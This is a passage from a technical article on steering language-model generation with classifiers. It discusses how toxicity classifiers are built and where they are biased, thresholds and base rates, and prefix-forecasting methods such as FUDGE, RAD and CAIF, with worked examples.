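where $n_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Adding a candidate word changes the logit by exactly that word's weight, so a program can score the whole vocabulary by looking the weights up in a table. This is very fast, and anyone can inspect the table.

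The disadvantage is that a word's weight is the same in every context. "Goal" pushes "Our goal is to cut costs" towards sports as much as it pushes a match report. BERT can learn to ignore "goal" in the first sentence and to recognise a match report that never uses the word, although the country-name errors show that it doesn't always do so. A word list is therefore probably good enough for keeping a story roughly about space travel, and a trained classifier is worth using when words have several senses or the topic has no distinctive vocabulary.

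### The Jigsaw data and toxic-bert

Many toxicity classifiers were trained on comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, helped to collect and label. The first collection comes from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowd workers judge whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack or harassment. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, too few to train on, so they added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. Agreement between workers was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

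A later version for a public competition has about 230,000 comments and six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) notes that a comment can have several of these labels.

The second collection, Civil Comments, contains 1.8 million comments from a defunct commenting platform for news sites. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the discussion. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) explains that the final label is the share of raters who found the comment toxic, so four out of five gives 0.8. Researchers usually count 0.5 or more as toxic, which covers about 8% of the comments.

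The classifier toxic-bert is a BERT model trained on the Wikipedia comments. In *Detoxify*, the model's documentation, Hanu reports a mean AUROC of 0.986 over the six labels, but warns that the model will probably classify a comment with swear words as toxic whatever the tone or intent, even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating. Hanu also warns that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library, so a guidance strength chosen with one may not suit the other.

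Detoxify also has a multilingual model, based on XLM-RoBERTa, for English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian. Its AUROC on validation data is 0.917, but this figure combines all the languages, so it could hide poor results in one of them. Much of the non-English training text was machine-translated from the Wikipedia comments, and these translations are unlikely to contain many insults that exist only in, say, Turkish.

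### Harmless text with high toxicity scores

Identity terms are the best-documented source of false positives. In Civil Comments, 28% of the comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so a classifier can lower its training error by treating the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the classifier behind Jigsaw's Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms, half of them clearly toxic and half clearly harmless.

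One of their measures is the probability that a toxic sentence without a given term gets a higher score than a harmless sentence that contains it. It should be close to 1.

| Term | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first version of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier usually scored a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. When both sentences contained the word, the classifier ranked them correctly 98% of the time. It could recognise abuse, but the word itself greatly raised the toxicity score. Jigsaw reduced this effect by adding harmless comments with the affected terms to the training data. On real comments, this helped mainly with short ones, for which Jigsaw had added the most data. Scores did not improve for comments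 about black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

Dialect causes similar errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review from October 2026, describes a 2019 experiment by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. All five labelled tweets in African American English as abusive much more often than tweets in Standard American English. The training labels explain part of this, because annotators in another experiment were less likely to call a tweet offensive after being told its likely dialect. A November 2025 audit, *How AI Fails*, still found a higher false-positive rate for African American English at every threshold except the extremes. The median toxicity score for posts in African American English was about 0.05, while most posts in Standard American English scored close to 0.

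Communities also reuse insults in friendly ways. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, contains only examples that its creators classified as harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, a small classifier trained on Jigsaw data flagged 7.8% of them as toxic, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.2%. The highest-scoring terms included reclaimed slurs and other slang, such as a compliment derived from a misogynistic insult. According to the 2026 review, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found in 2021 that many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

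There is less direct evidence on quotation, but the Wikipedia labels make errors more likely. Wulczyn and colleagues' rating form listed an attack "being reported or quoted" as one kind of attack, but their labels don't distinguish it from the other kinds. A comment such as "Bob said Henri sucks" could therefore become a positive example. A classifier trained on such labels has little basis for distinguishing an insult from a complaint about one.

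*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (April 2026) introduced a corpus of 300 posts that covers several of these cases. Each post contains one of three slurs and was judged by at least five members of the relevant community. *Policy Over Purpose*, a November 2026 audit of moderation by large language models, uses the same posts. The labels record whether the slur occurs in a quote, sarcasm, counter-speech or a discussion of the word itself, so a developer can check each use separately. With 100 posts per slur, though, a developer will see only large differences.

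### Abuse without abusive words

A classifier that relies on offensive words will also miss abuse that contains none. "People like you always find someone else to pay your bills" is insulting, but every word in it is ordinary. The high scores on template sentences are not evidence that a classifier can detect this kind of abuse, because Borkan and colleagues deliberately made those sentences simple and obvious.

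The training labels can contain the same omissions. The October 2026 review cites evidence that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic, and African American English as more toxic, than other annotators did. Training on their labels would produce false negatives for anti-Black language and false positives for African American English.

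Context is hard for newer systems too. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026) compared a toxicity detector with human labels on Reddit posts about AI. In a sample from polarised communities, the detector missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25 others, mostly because strong criticism is hard to distinguish from toxicity. These errors nearly cancel in the overall toxicity rate, so a rate that looks accurate is weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

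### Thresholds and base rates

To filter finished texts, a developer has to choose a classifier score above which a text counts as toxic. The share of flagged texts that really are toxic depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all texts that are toxic. Suppose 2% of 10,000 texts are toxic, and at the chosen threshold the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches 180 of the 200 toxic texts but also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only 27% of the 670 flagged texts are toxic.

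With base rate π, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, precision is

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table varies the base rate while holding recall and the false-positive rate fixed. The second row uses the base rate in the full Wikipedia dataset, and the fourth uses the rate in its random sample.

| Share of texts that are toxic | Toxic texts flagged | False alarms | Precision |
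|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 |
| 11.7% | 1,053 | 442 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 0.27 |
| 0.9% | 81 | 496 | 0.14 |

The same classifier would score very well on a balanced test set and poorly on ordinary Wikipedia comments. In a general sample of posts from AI communities, the detector in *Anti-AI in the Wild* flagged 3.1%, while people marked 1.8% as toxic. Even if the detector caught every toxic post, only about 58% of its flags would be correct.

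Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more toxic texts. If a stricter threshold lowered recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 1%, the classifier in the 2% example would catch 140 toxic texts with 98 false alarms. Precision would rise to 0.59, but the classifier would miss 60 toxic texts instead of 20. The better threshold depends on how harmful each error is. If the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, this gives 0.2. No single threshold will work well for every group if harmless texts about one group score as high as toxic texts about others.

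### Why a good threshold does not make a good guide

The guidance rule uses every candidate's score and has no threshold, so the difference between two scores matters even when both are far below 0.5. For example, squaring every toxicity probability and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would not change any of a filter's decisions. But in guidance with a negative α, squaring the probabilities has the same effect as doubling α.

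How the program uses the score also matters. As described earlier, it can weight candidates by one minus the toxicity probability *p*, or by *p* with a negative exponent. It can also add a multiple of the score to the generator's logits. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) analyses a method that does this. The table shows the factor by which each option would favour the less toxic of two candidates. The last column uses an arbitrary multiplier of 10.

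| Toxicity scores of the two candidates | Weight 1 − *p* | Weight *p*⁻¹ | Subtract 10*p* from the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.10 | 1.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 and 0.95 | 8 | 1.6 | 33 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both candidates in the first row and reject both in the second. With a negative exponent, the difference between two apparently harmless candidates matters most. Sitdikov and colleagues guided GPT-2 with toxic-bert's probabilities and compared the first two options on 1,000 prompts. The negative exponent produced less toxic text with lower perplexity, so they used it in their main experiments, with α = −5. At that strength, the factor of 10 in the table becomes 100,000. Small errors in very low scores could therefore dominate the choice of token, though they would hardly affect a filter. For example, a classifier might give harmless African American English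 a score of 0.05 and a similar text in Standard American English a score of 0.005.

The meaning of the score also depends on the training labels. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that a model trained on the share of raters who call a text an attack predicts that share, while a model trained on the majority's verdict predicts how likely a majority is to call it one. If each of ten raters has a 30% chance of calling a comment an attack, the first model should output 0.3 and the second about 0.05. Both outputs are right, but the models need different guidance strengths.

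Some methods combine guidance with a cut-off. GeDi, for example, weights tokens by their probability of the wanted class and then removes those with low values, but it keeps every token whose probability is above a set level. A threshold chosen for filtering finished texts would still need testing as a cut-off during decoding.

### Whose definition of toxicity

All these tests assume that the correct label is known. Wulczyn and colleagues doubted this from the start, writing that "there is no single true class" for personal attacks, because people judge the same comment differently. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) criticises the Jigsaw data for merging the raters' answers into a single label treated as the truth. On this view, a false positive may just be a disagreement between the raters and the people who wrote the text.

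In practice, a classifier doesn't need a universal definition of toxicity. A developer can write a policy, choose people who understand the texts, and ask them whether each text breaks the policy. For example, the policy in *Jagged Judges* (August 2026), a study of language models as judges, covers mockery and implicit toxicity, including coded language and seemingly neutral statements that marginalise a group. Academic discussion, quotes for analysis and genuine questions are not inherently toxic under the policy. These rules settle several of the cases that the Jigsaw definition leaves open.

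Choosing the annotators is harder, since members of a community may disagree about reclaimed words too. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) studies how raters' identities affect their labels, using 25,500 comments, of which 8,500 mention African Americans, 8,500 mention LGBTQ people and 8,500 mention neither. A developer can copy this design on a small scale and compare the rater groups' labels before merging them.

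Where raters still disagree, it is better to keep their disagreement in the labels. When Wulczyn and colleagues trained their best type of model on the share of raters who chose each label instead of the majority verdict, its rank correlation with those shares rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Its AUROC for predicting the majority verdict also rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.966.

I think the reply succeeds for guidance, which needs a clear target more than a universal truth. But it only works if the classifier has learned the policy. Toxic-bert learned crowd workers' judgements of old Wikipedia comments, not the new policy. The developer can still use the policy to label the generator's own texts, as in the test for emotion classifiers, but should also check how the classifier ranks the texts that score well below 0.5.

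## Getting a classifier to score unfinished text

All the tests described so far use complete texts, so a classifier can pass them and still steer generation poorly. During decoding, the classifier has to predict from a fragment such as "The film was not" whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, but a whole-text classifier scores the fragment as if it were finished.

### Whole-text scores on fragments

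The clearest recent measurements come from reward models for chatbots, which developers usually train only on complete answers. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven this way, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested how often they picked the better of two answers to a prompt. They were right 84% to 94% of the time on complete answers, but only 48% to 60% of the time on the first half of each answer, where guessing would score 50%. A different training loss raised the largest model's accuracy on first halves from 60% to 89%, which shows that they did contain useful evidence.

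*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a DeBERTa reward model. Over 50 prompts, the model's scores for the first block of an answer correlated at 0.51 with its scores for the finished answer, rising to 0.97 by the third block. Some of this correlation may come from differences between the prompts. Guidance has to compare continuations of the same prefix, so Nikulkov's test is closer to the task. Sentiment may also be easier to detect halfway through a text than overall quality. Sitdikov and colleagues guided GPT-2 with whole-text classifiers, so these can be of some use on fragments, but their scores are likely to be least reliable early in a text, when most of it is undecided.

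### Labelling every prefix with the outcome

Yang and Klein's FUDGE, short for "future discriminators for generation", trains the classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the finished text's label. The prefix "The film was not" is therefore a positive example when it comes from a positive review that continues "the disaster I had feared", and a negative example when it comes from a negative review that continues "worth the ticket".

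Training on these contradictory labels teaches the classifier to forecast. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If 100 training reviews begin with "The film was not" and 30 of them are positive, the average loss for this prefix is lowest when the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.3, which is the forecast that the guidance rule needs.

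A forecast can also favour words that help only later. Yang and Klein steered one text towards the topic of space, and it included the phrase "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on their list of space words, but it made a listed word, "Earth", more likely to follow. In a couplet where the tenth syllable of a line had to rhyme with "fear", the guided model wrote "pretty" after the seventh syllable, which made "clear" the tenth.

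### Why exact forecasts give the exact distribution

With perfect forecasts and α = 1, each guided step multiplies the generator's probability by the new forecast and divides it by the previous one. If *q* stands for the guided probability, the intermediate forecasts cancel over a text $X$ of *n* tokens:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = p(X) \cdot \frac{p(a \mid x_{\le 1})}{p(a)} \cdot \frac{p(a \mid x_{\le 2})}{p(a \mid x_{\le 1})} \cdots \frac{p(a \mid X)}{p(a \mid x_{<n})} = \frac{p(X)\,p(a \mid X)}{p(a)} = p(X \mid a)$$

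Mathematicians call this telescoping. The resulting distribution is the same one a developer would get by sampling unlimited drafts from the unguided generator and keeping only those with the attribute.

In an invented example, every review consists of "The film was" and two more words. The generator writes "not" with probability 0.4 and "very" with probability 0.6. "Bad" and "good" are equally likely after "not", and "good" has probability 0.7 after "very". The correct predicted probability of a positive review is therefore 0.5 after "not" and 0.7 after "very".

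| Last two words | Generator alone | Correct forecasts, α = 1 | "Not" scored 0.1, α = 1 | Correct forecasts, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad (positive) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| not good (negative) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| very good (positive) | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| very bad (negative) | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With correct forecasts and α = 1, the two positive reviews keep their original ratio of 20 to 42. In the next column, a whole-text classifier treats "The film was not" as a negative review and scores it 0.1. Every finished review is still positive, but "not bad" becomes less than a third as common as it should be. A test that measured only sentiment would miss this loss of variety.

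The last column shows why α = 2 isn't exact even with perfect forecasts. The total that each step divides by no longer equals the square of the previous forecast, so the terms don't cancel. Yang and Klein's program is also slightly inexact because, to save time, it considers only the generator's 200 most probable tokens at each step.

### What prefix classifiers have achieved

Yang and Klein tested topic control on GPT-2 Medium with seven topics and 20 openings. They defined each topic by a list of words and trained a small classifier to predict whether a given word would appear later in the text. The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads from left to right. Crowd workers then compared 420 guided texts with texts from four other methods, one method at a time.

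| Other method | On topic: other method | On topic: FUDGE | Fluency (1–5): other method | Fluency (1–5): FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided GPT-2 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | 0.49 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM | 0.45 | 0.74 | 4.05 | 4.16 |

The fixed bonus is the most informative comparison because it used the same word lists but only made the listed words more likely as the next token. It often produced texts that kept repeating those words. Forecasting did better on both topic and fluency.

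The results for formality were much weaker. Yang and Klein guided a model that translates Spanish conversations into English, and measured accuracy with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. Without fine-tuning the translation model, guidance raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations reached a formality of 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.87, so it lost much of the meaning. Many of FUDGE's changes only corrected punctuation or capital letters. The classifier that guided the model and the one that scored formality were both trained on GYAFC, where formal text also tends to be tidier, so these corrections may account for part of the small gain.

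FUDGE also works on a much larger generator with a BERT-type classifier. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) steered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 towards Japanese that beginners can follow. They fine-tuned ModernBERT to predict a sentence's difficulty from an unfinished version of it. Six learners found 83.3% of the guided replies comprehensible, compared with 39.4% when only the prompt asked for simple Japanese. The difference is large, though the learners judged just 36 replies per method.

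### Giving longer prefixes more weight

FUDGE's training treats the first word of a text and its last word as equally good evidence. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, gave longer prefixes more weight. Their method, RAD, uses a small left-to-right model that outputs a score $r_t$ after each token *t*. For a text of *l* tokens with a label *y* between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - y)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

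In a text of 20 tokens, the complete text has 20 times the weight of the first token alone, and the 10 longest prefixes have 74% of the total weight. Giving short prefixes less weight makes sense because the first few words usually reveal little about the outcome. Deng and Raffel still include every prefix because they want the score to reflect both the text so far and how it is likely to continue.

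Training with squared error also produces forecasts, because the error is lowest when the score equals the average label. This loss can also use the fractional labels in Civil Comments directly. Deng and Raffel trained GPT-2 Small on those comments and used it to guide GPT-2 Large, with 25 continuations for each prompt. At a moderate steering strength, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 26% to 1.4%, while perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.1. However, their method, RAD, adds a multiple of the score to the generator's logits, so the exact derivation, which uses the score's logarithm, doesn't apply.

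The analysis by Troshin and colleagues implies that when training texts share a prefix, this weighting makes short texts count more than long ones. The best score for the prefix is a weighted average of the texts' labels, and the weights within each text add up to 1. If every word is one token, "The film was not" has a weight of 4/15 in a five-token review but only 4/210 in a 20-token review, so the short review counts 14 times as much. If short reviews tend to be harsher than long ones, the forecast for this prefix will be too low.

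Nikulkov's improved results come from a similar loss, with a squared penalty at every prefix, but the target is the model's own score for the finished answer instead of a label. A second penalty discourages jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. The largest model lost no accuracy on complete answers, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, reached only 64% and 58% on half-finished ones. That is a bad sign for guidance because guiding classifiers are usually even smaller, although most attributes should be easier to predict than the overall quality of an answer.

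### Missing continuations

In practice, a training set rarely contains 100 reviews with the same opening. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out that each prefix typically has only one or a few continuations in the training data. Troshin and colleagues note that most combinations of a prefix and a next token never occur. So beyond the first few words, the classifier's forecasts depend on how well it generalises from similar prefixes.

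The training texts may also continue differently from how the generator would. In the derivation, $p(a \mid x_{\le i})$ is a prediction about the generator's continuation, but a classifier trained on film reviews predicts how reviewers would continue. After "The film was not", a reviewer may be about to complain, while a polite chatbot may be about to soften the criticism. Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch for topics and poetry by training on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2, but they trained their formality classifier on sentences written by people.

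A developer can copy the first approach by sampling complete texts from the unguided generator, labelling them with a whole-text classifier, and training a prefix classifier to predict each text's label from any of its prefixes. The prefix classifier will learn some of the whole-text classifier's errors, but the whole-text classifier will only have to score complete texts.

The developer can test the forecasts directly with the same tools. The generator completes each of 50 prefixes 100 times, and the whole-text classifier scores the completions. For each prefix, the developer compares the share of completions that have the attribute with the prefix classifier's forecast. If the true share is 0.3, 100 completions will usually give an estimate within 0.09 of it. The prefixes should include some that the generator rarely writes, because strong guidance will lead it to write text like them.

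### When the classifier's preference is too weak

Even a good forecast may not change which token the generator chooses. Laabid and Garg analysed this problem in chemistry in *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (May 2026). Their generator proposes ingredients for making a target molecule, written as a string of symbols. A classifier steers it towards a particular type of reaction, using the same guidance rule as for ordinary text.

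Let *g* be the generator's favourite next token and *t* the token that leads to the attribute. For *t* to overtake *g*, the classifier has to satisfy

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x_{<i}, t)}{p(a \mid x_{<i}, g)} \;>\; \frac{1}{\alpha} \log \frac{p(g \mid x_{<i})}{p(t \mid x_{<i})}$$

Laabid and Garg call the left side token-level discriminability. If the generator gives *g* 10 times the probability of *t*, and the classifier scores *t* at 0.9 and *g* at 0.3, the left side is log 3, or 1.10. Since log 10 is 2.30, α has to be above about 2.1. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, α would have to be almost 20. The classifier ranks the right token, *t*, higher in both cases, so a test of its ranking alone would not reveal the difference.

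The condition matters most for greedy decoding. It matters less for beam search, which keeps several high-scoring partial texts at each step and so can keep *t* even when it ranks second. Sampling can choose *t* even at α = 1, where the odds against it are 10 to 3 instead of 10 to 1. The condition can also fail when the classifier is right. With perfect forecasts and α = 1, *t* overtakes *g* exactly when *t* is more common than *g* among the generator's texts that have the attribute. In the example, *g* is more common, so the exact conditional distribution still favours *g*.

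Laabid and Garg argue that cross-entropy training often can't measure the gap accurately enough. Suppose 5% of the texts that continue a prefix have the attribute, and 5% of those use *g* as the next token. To score *g* correctly, the classifier has to learn how often texts with *g* have the attribute, but only 1 in 400 texts with this prefix has both. The variance of the estimated log gap is roughly 1 divided by the number of such examples. Laabid and Garg calculate that a reliable estimate takes about 10 to 30 examples per prefix, or 4,000 to 12,000 training texts with the same prefix. Chemical datasets contain far fewer.

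This calculation assumes that the classifier only counts outcomes for each prefix separately. A neural network can apply what it learned from "The movie wasn't" to "The film was not". The result therefore suggests that cross-entropy may do poorly on rare attributes and unusual prefixes, but it doesn't prove that cross-entropy fails. The Japanese experiment shows that a prefix classifier can work in ordinary language without thousands of copies of each prefix.

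### Training the classifier to win against the generator

Laabid and Garg's remedy has two parts. First, they copy each training prefix, replace its last token with a random one and label the copy as wrong, which makes the classifier more sensitive to single tokens. Second, they add a ranking loss. It compares the correct next token *t* with the generator's favourite alternative *g*, using the sum of the generator's and the classifier's log-probabilities:

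$$s(v) = \log p(v \mid x_{<i}) + \log p(a \mid x_{<i}, v), \qquad L_{\text{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma + s(g) - s(t)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once *t* beats *g* by the margin γ, set to 1. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the generator's preference puts *t* behind by 1.2, so the loss is 2.2. To bring it to zero without changing the score of *t*, the classifier would have to lower the score of *g* to about 0.03, even if 0.3 were the correct forecast. The ranking loss therefore gives up calibration for stronger control. Training also includes cross-entropy, so the final scores are a compromise.

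A search program using the unguided generator found complete recipes for 16.8% of 190 hard-to-make molecules. Guidance towards a reaction type raised this to 78.4%, and guidance towards a chosen starting material raised it to 95.3%. These gains overstate the value of the ranking loss because the guided program had information that the unguided one lacked. To simulate a chemist's request, Laabid and Garg took the target for each step from a known recipe. When they used the reaction types only to direct the search, without changing token probabilities, the program still found recipes for 76% of the molecules.

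A second generator, trained on the benchmark's own collection of reactions, solved 81% without guidance and 91% with either kind. With reaction-type guidance, however, its recipes' average score on an automatic plausibility check fell from 0.26 to 0.05. Comparisons between classifiers give better evidence for the ranking loss: accuracy on partial strings fell when Laabid and Garg removed it. Generating candidates for a single reaction step took four to five times as long with guidance.

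Laabid and Garg tested the method only on chemistry, and it may not transfer to prose unchanged. In ordinary text, many next words are equally good. If a positive training review says "The movie was superb" and the generator gives "film" a higher probability than "movie", the ranking loss lowers the score of "film", although the choice has nothing to do with sentiment. Training on random last tokens might mainly teach the classifier to recognise nonsense. The ranking loss also depends on the generator's probabilities, so a developer would have to retrain the classifier for every new generator.

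### Scoring longer drafts

Another solution is to let the generator write more before the classifier scores anything. The simplest version ranks complete drafts. Jin and colleagues generated five drafts per reply and ranked them by counting difficult words. In simulated conversations, this lowered the share of words above the learner's level from 15.7% to 14.7%. FUDGE lowered it to 13.3% at the strength they used with the learners.

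*BEAMR* (Landsman, Chen and Zaidi, 2022) ranks shorter pieces of text. Beam search proposes several varied continuations, a classifier scores them, and the program samples one according to the combined scores, then repeats. In the paper's sentiment experiment, five candidates of seven tokens each worked best. The classifier receives ordinary text, so it doesn't need to use the same tokens as the generator.

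On Yang and Klein's translation task, with the same formality classifier, BEAMR reached a formality of 0.63 and a BLEU of 18.47, both higher than FUDGE's results. With a fine-tuned translation model, BEAMR's formality was again 0.63, compared with 0.48 for FUDGE, but its BLEU was lower (21.14 compared with 22.18). Landsman and colleagues adjusted BEAMR's strength while FUDGE's α stayed at 1, so some of the extra formality may simply come from stronger guidance.

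Ranking can only choose among texts that the generator proposes. When Landsman and colleagues used ranking to try to continue positive openings in a negative way, 73% of the results were still positive, compared with 38% for DExperts, which changes the token probabilities directly.

A third approach, sequential Monte Carlo, develops several partial drafts at once. It weights each draft by a forecast of its success, and periodically drops weak drafts and duplicates strong ones. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) contrasts this with FUDGE, which follows a single path and can't return to an earlier choice. The paper's forecasts come from short programs that check grammar, so they need no labelled data, but no such program exists for joy or sarcasm.

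### Editing a whole sentence

Mix and Match abandons left-to-right writing altogether, so a whole-text classifier never has to forecast how the generator will continue. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, start with a prompt followed by a fixed number of masks. The program repeatedly picks a position, hides the token there and lets BERT propose a replacement from the context on both sides. It then compares the old and new sentences by their energy, which is lower for better sentences:

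$$E(X) = E_{\text{BERT}}(X) - \alpha \log p(a \mid X)$$

The first term measures fluency and the second uses the classifier's probability for the whole sentence. The program aims to sample sentences in proportion to $e^{-E(X)}$, which is a fluency score multiplied by $p(a \mid X)^{\alpha}$. This is the guidance rule applied to complete sentences, with BERT in place of the generator. It accepts a change from $X$ to $X'$ at position *i* with probability

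$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-E(X')} \; p_{\text{BERT}}(x_i \mid \text{rest})}{e^{-E(X)} \; p_{\text{BERT}}(x'_i \mid \text{rest})}\right)$$

The BERT probabilities correct for BERT proposing some words more often than others. Suppose "The film was not good" has a positive probability of 0.05, "The film was not bad" has 0.8, and BERT gives "good" and "bad" equal probability. At α = 1, the program always accepts the change from "good" to "bad" and accepts the reverse change 1 time in 16. The program goes over the whole sentence 8 to 15 times.

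On FUDGE's topic task, people preferred Mix and Match to FUDGE for fluency in 63.5% of comparisons, but its texts used fewer topic words (a score of 1.21 against 1.45). Mireshghallah and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of topic words for this task, so the result is weak evidence about whole-text classifiers. In the sentiment task, where they did use a BERT classifier, people preferred Mix and Match to PPLM for fluency in 71% of comparisons at 12 tokens, but only 47% at 50 tokens. The guiding classifier labelled about 95% of the texts with the intended sentiment, while a different classifier agreed for only 65% to 69%. A whole-text classifier can evidently still be wrong about the unusual sentences that an editing program finds.

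Mix and Match is also slow, taking 8 seconds to produce a 20-token text, compared with 0.4 seconds for FUDGE. It may be more useful for revising short drafts from another generator, with an extra penalty for each changed token. On restaurant and shop reviews, it reversed the sentiment of 90% of sentences, according to the second classifier, and changed an average of fewer than three tokens per sentence.

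## Reweighting the next token with a separate BERT classifier

The most direct way to use a BERT classifier is to combine its probabilities with the generator's before choosing each token, without changing either model. Sitdikov and colleagues call their version CAIF. It works with almost any text classifier, including whole-text classifiers such as toxic-bert, but it is slow because the classifier has to score every candidate token separately.

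### The decoding loop

To write one token, CAIF goes through these steps:

1. Run the generator on the prefix to get the log-probability of every token in its vocabulary.
2. Keep the *j* most probable tokens as candidates. Sitdikov and colleagues used *j* = 100.
3. Append each candidate to the prefix and convert the result to plain text.
4. Run the classifier on all *j* texts in one batch, and take the logarithm of each attribute probability.
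5. Add α times this log score to the candidate's log-probability.
6. Keep the *k* candidates with the highest totals (20 in the main experiments), rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and sample one.
7. Add the sampled token to the prefix and start again.

The conversion to plain text is necessary because BERT and GPT-2 split text into different tokens. The conversion lets a developer pair any classifier with any generator, but the classifier sometimes receives text that ends partway through a word. If the generator writes "wonderful" as "wonder" and "ful", BERT first scores "The soup was wonder". Many BERT models also lowercase their input, so they can't distinguish candidates that differ only in capital letters.

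Limiting the candidates saves time and protects the text from the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly scores a nonsense token at 0.9 and the generator's most probable token at 0.1. At α = 5, these scores favour the nonsense token by a factor of 59,049, enough for a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 to overtake one with a probability of 0.5. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) keeps the less probable tokens but assigns each of them the classifier's score for the prefix alone. Rare words then remain possible, but the classifier can't favour one over another.

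Here is one step with invented numbers. The prefix is "The service was", the attribute is positive sentiment, and there are three candidates.

| Candidate token | Generator alone | Classifier's score | Guided, α = 1 | Guided, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| slow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

For "excellent" at α = 3, the total is log 0.3 + 3 log 0.9 = −1.52, and exp(−1.52) = 0.219. The other two candidates get 0.108 and 0.0002. The three values sum to 0.327, so the probability of "excellent" is 0.219 / 0.327 = 0.67. If the scores are correct forecasts, 3% of positive reviews with this opening continue with "slow" ("slow but charming", for example). At α = 3, the program almost never writes such reviews.

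### Two formulas for avoiding toxicity

To steer away from toxicity, the program can multiply each candidate's probability by $(1-p)^{\alpha}$ with a positive α, or by $p^{\alpha}$ with a negative α, where *p* is the classifier's probability of toxicity. The second formula worked better for Sitdikov and colleagues, although only the first follows from Bayes' rule, and only at α = 1. The table shows how strongly each formula favours the less toxic of two candidates when |α| = 5.

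| Toxicity scores of the two candidates | $(1-p)^{5}$ | $p^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 1.05 | 32 |
| 0.10 and 0.40 | 7.6 | 1,024 |
| 0.95 and 0.99 | 3,125 | 1.2 |

After a harmless prompt, most candidates score near zero, where the positive power hardly affects the choice. The negative power affects it even when a word is only slightly more likely to lead to toxic text, which probably explains its better results.

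After a toxic prompt, however, the negative power has little effect. The classifier's input includes the prompt, so every candidate may score close to 1, and the formula then gives them all nearly the same weight. Sitdikov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they grouped prompts by toxicity, CAIF produced less toxic text than DExperts for prompts scored below 0.75, but DExperts did better on the most toxic prompts, though with much higher perplexity.

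### The test on 10,000 prompts

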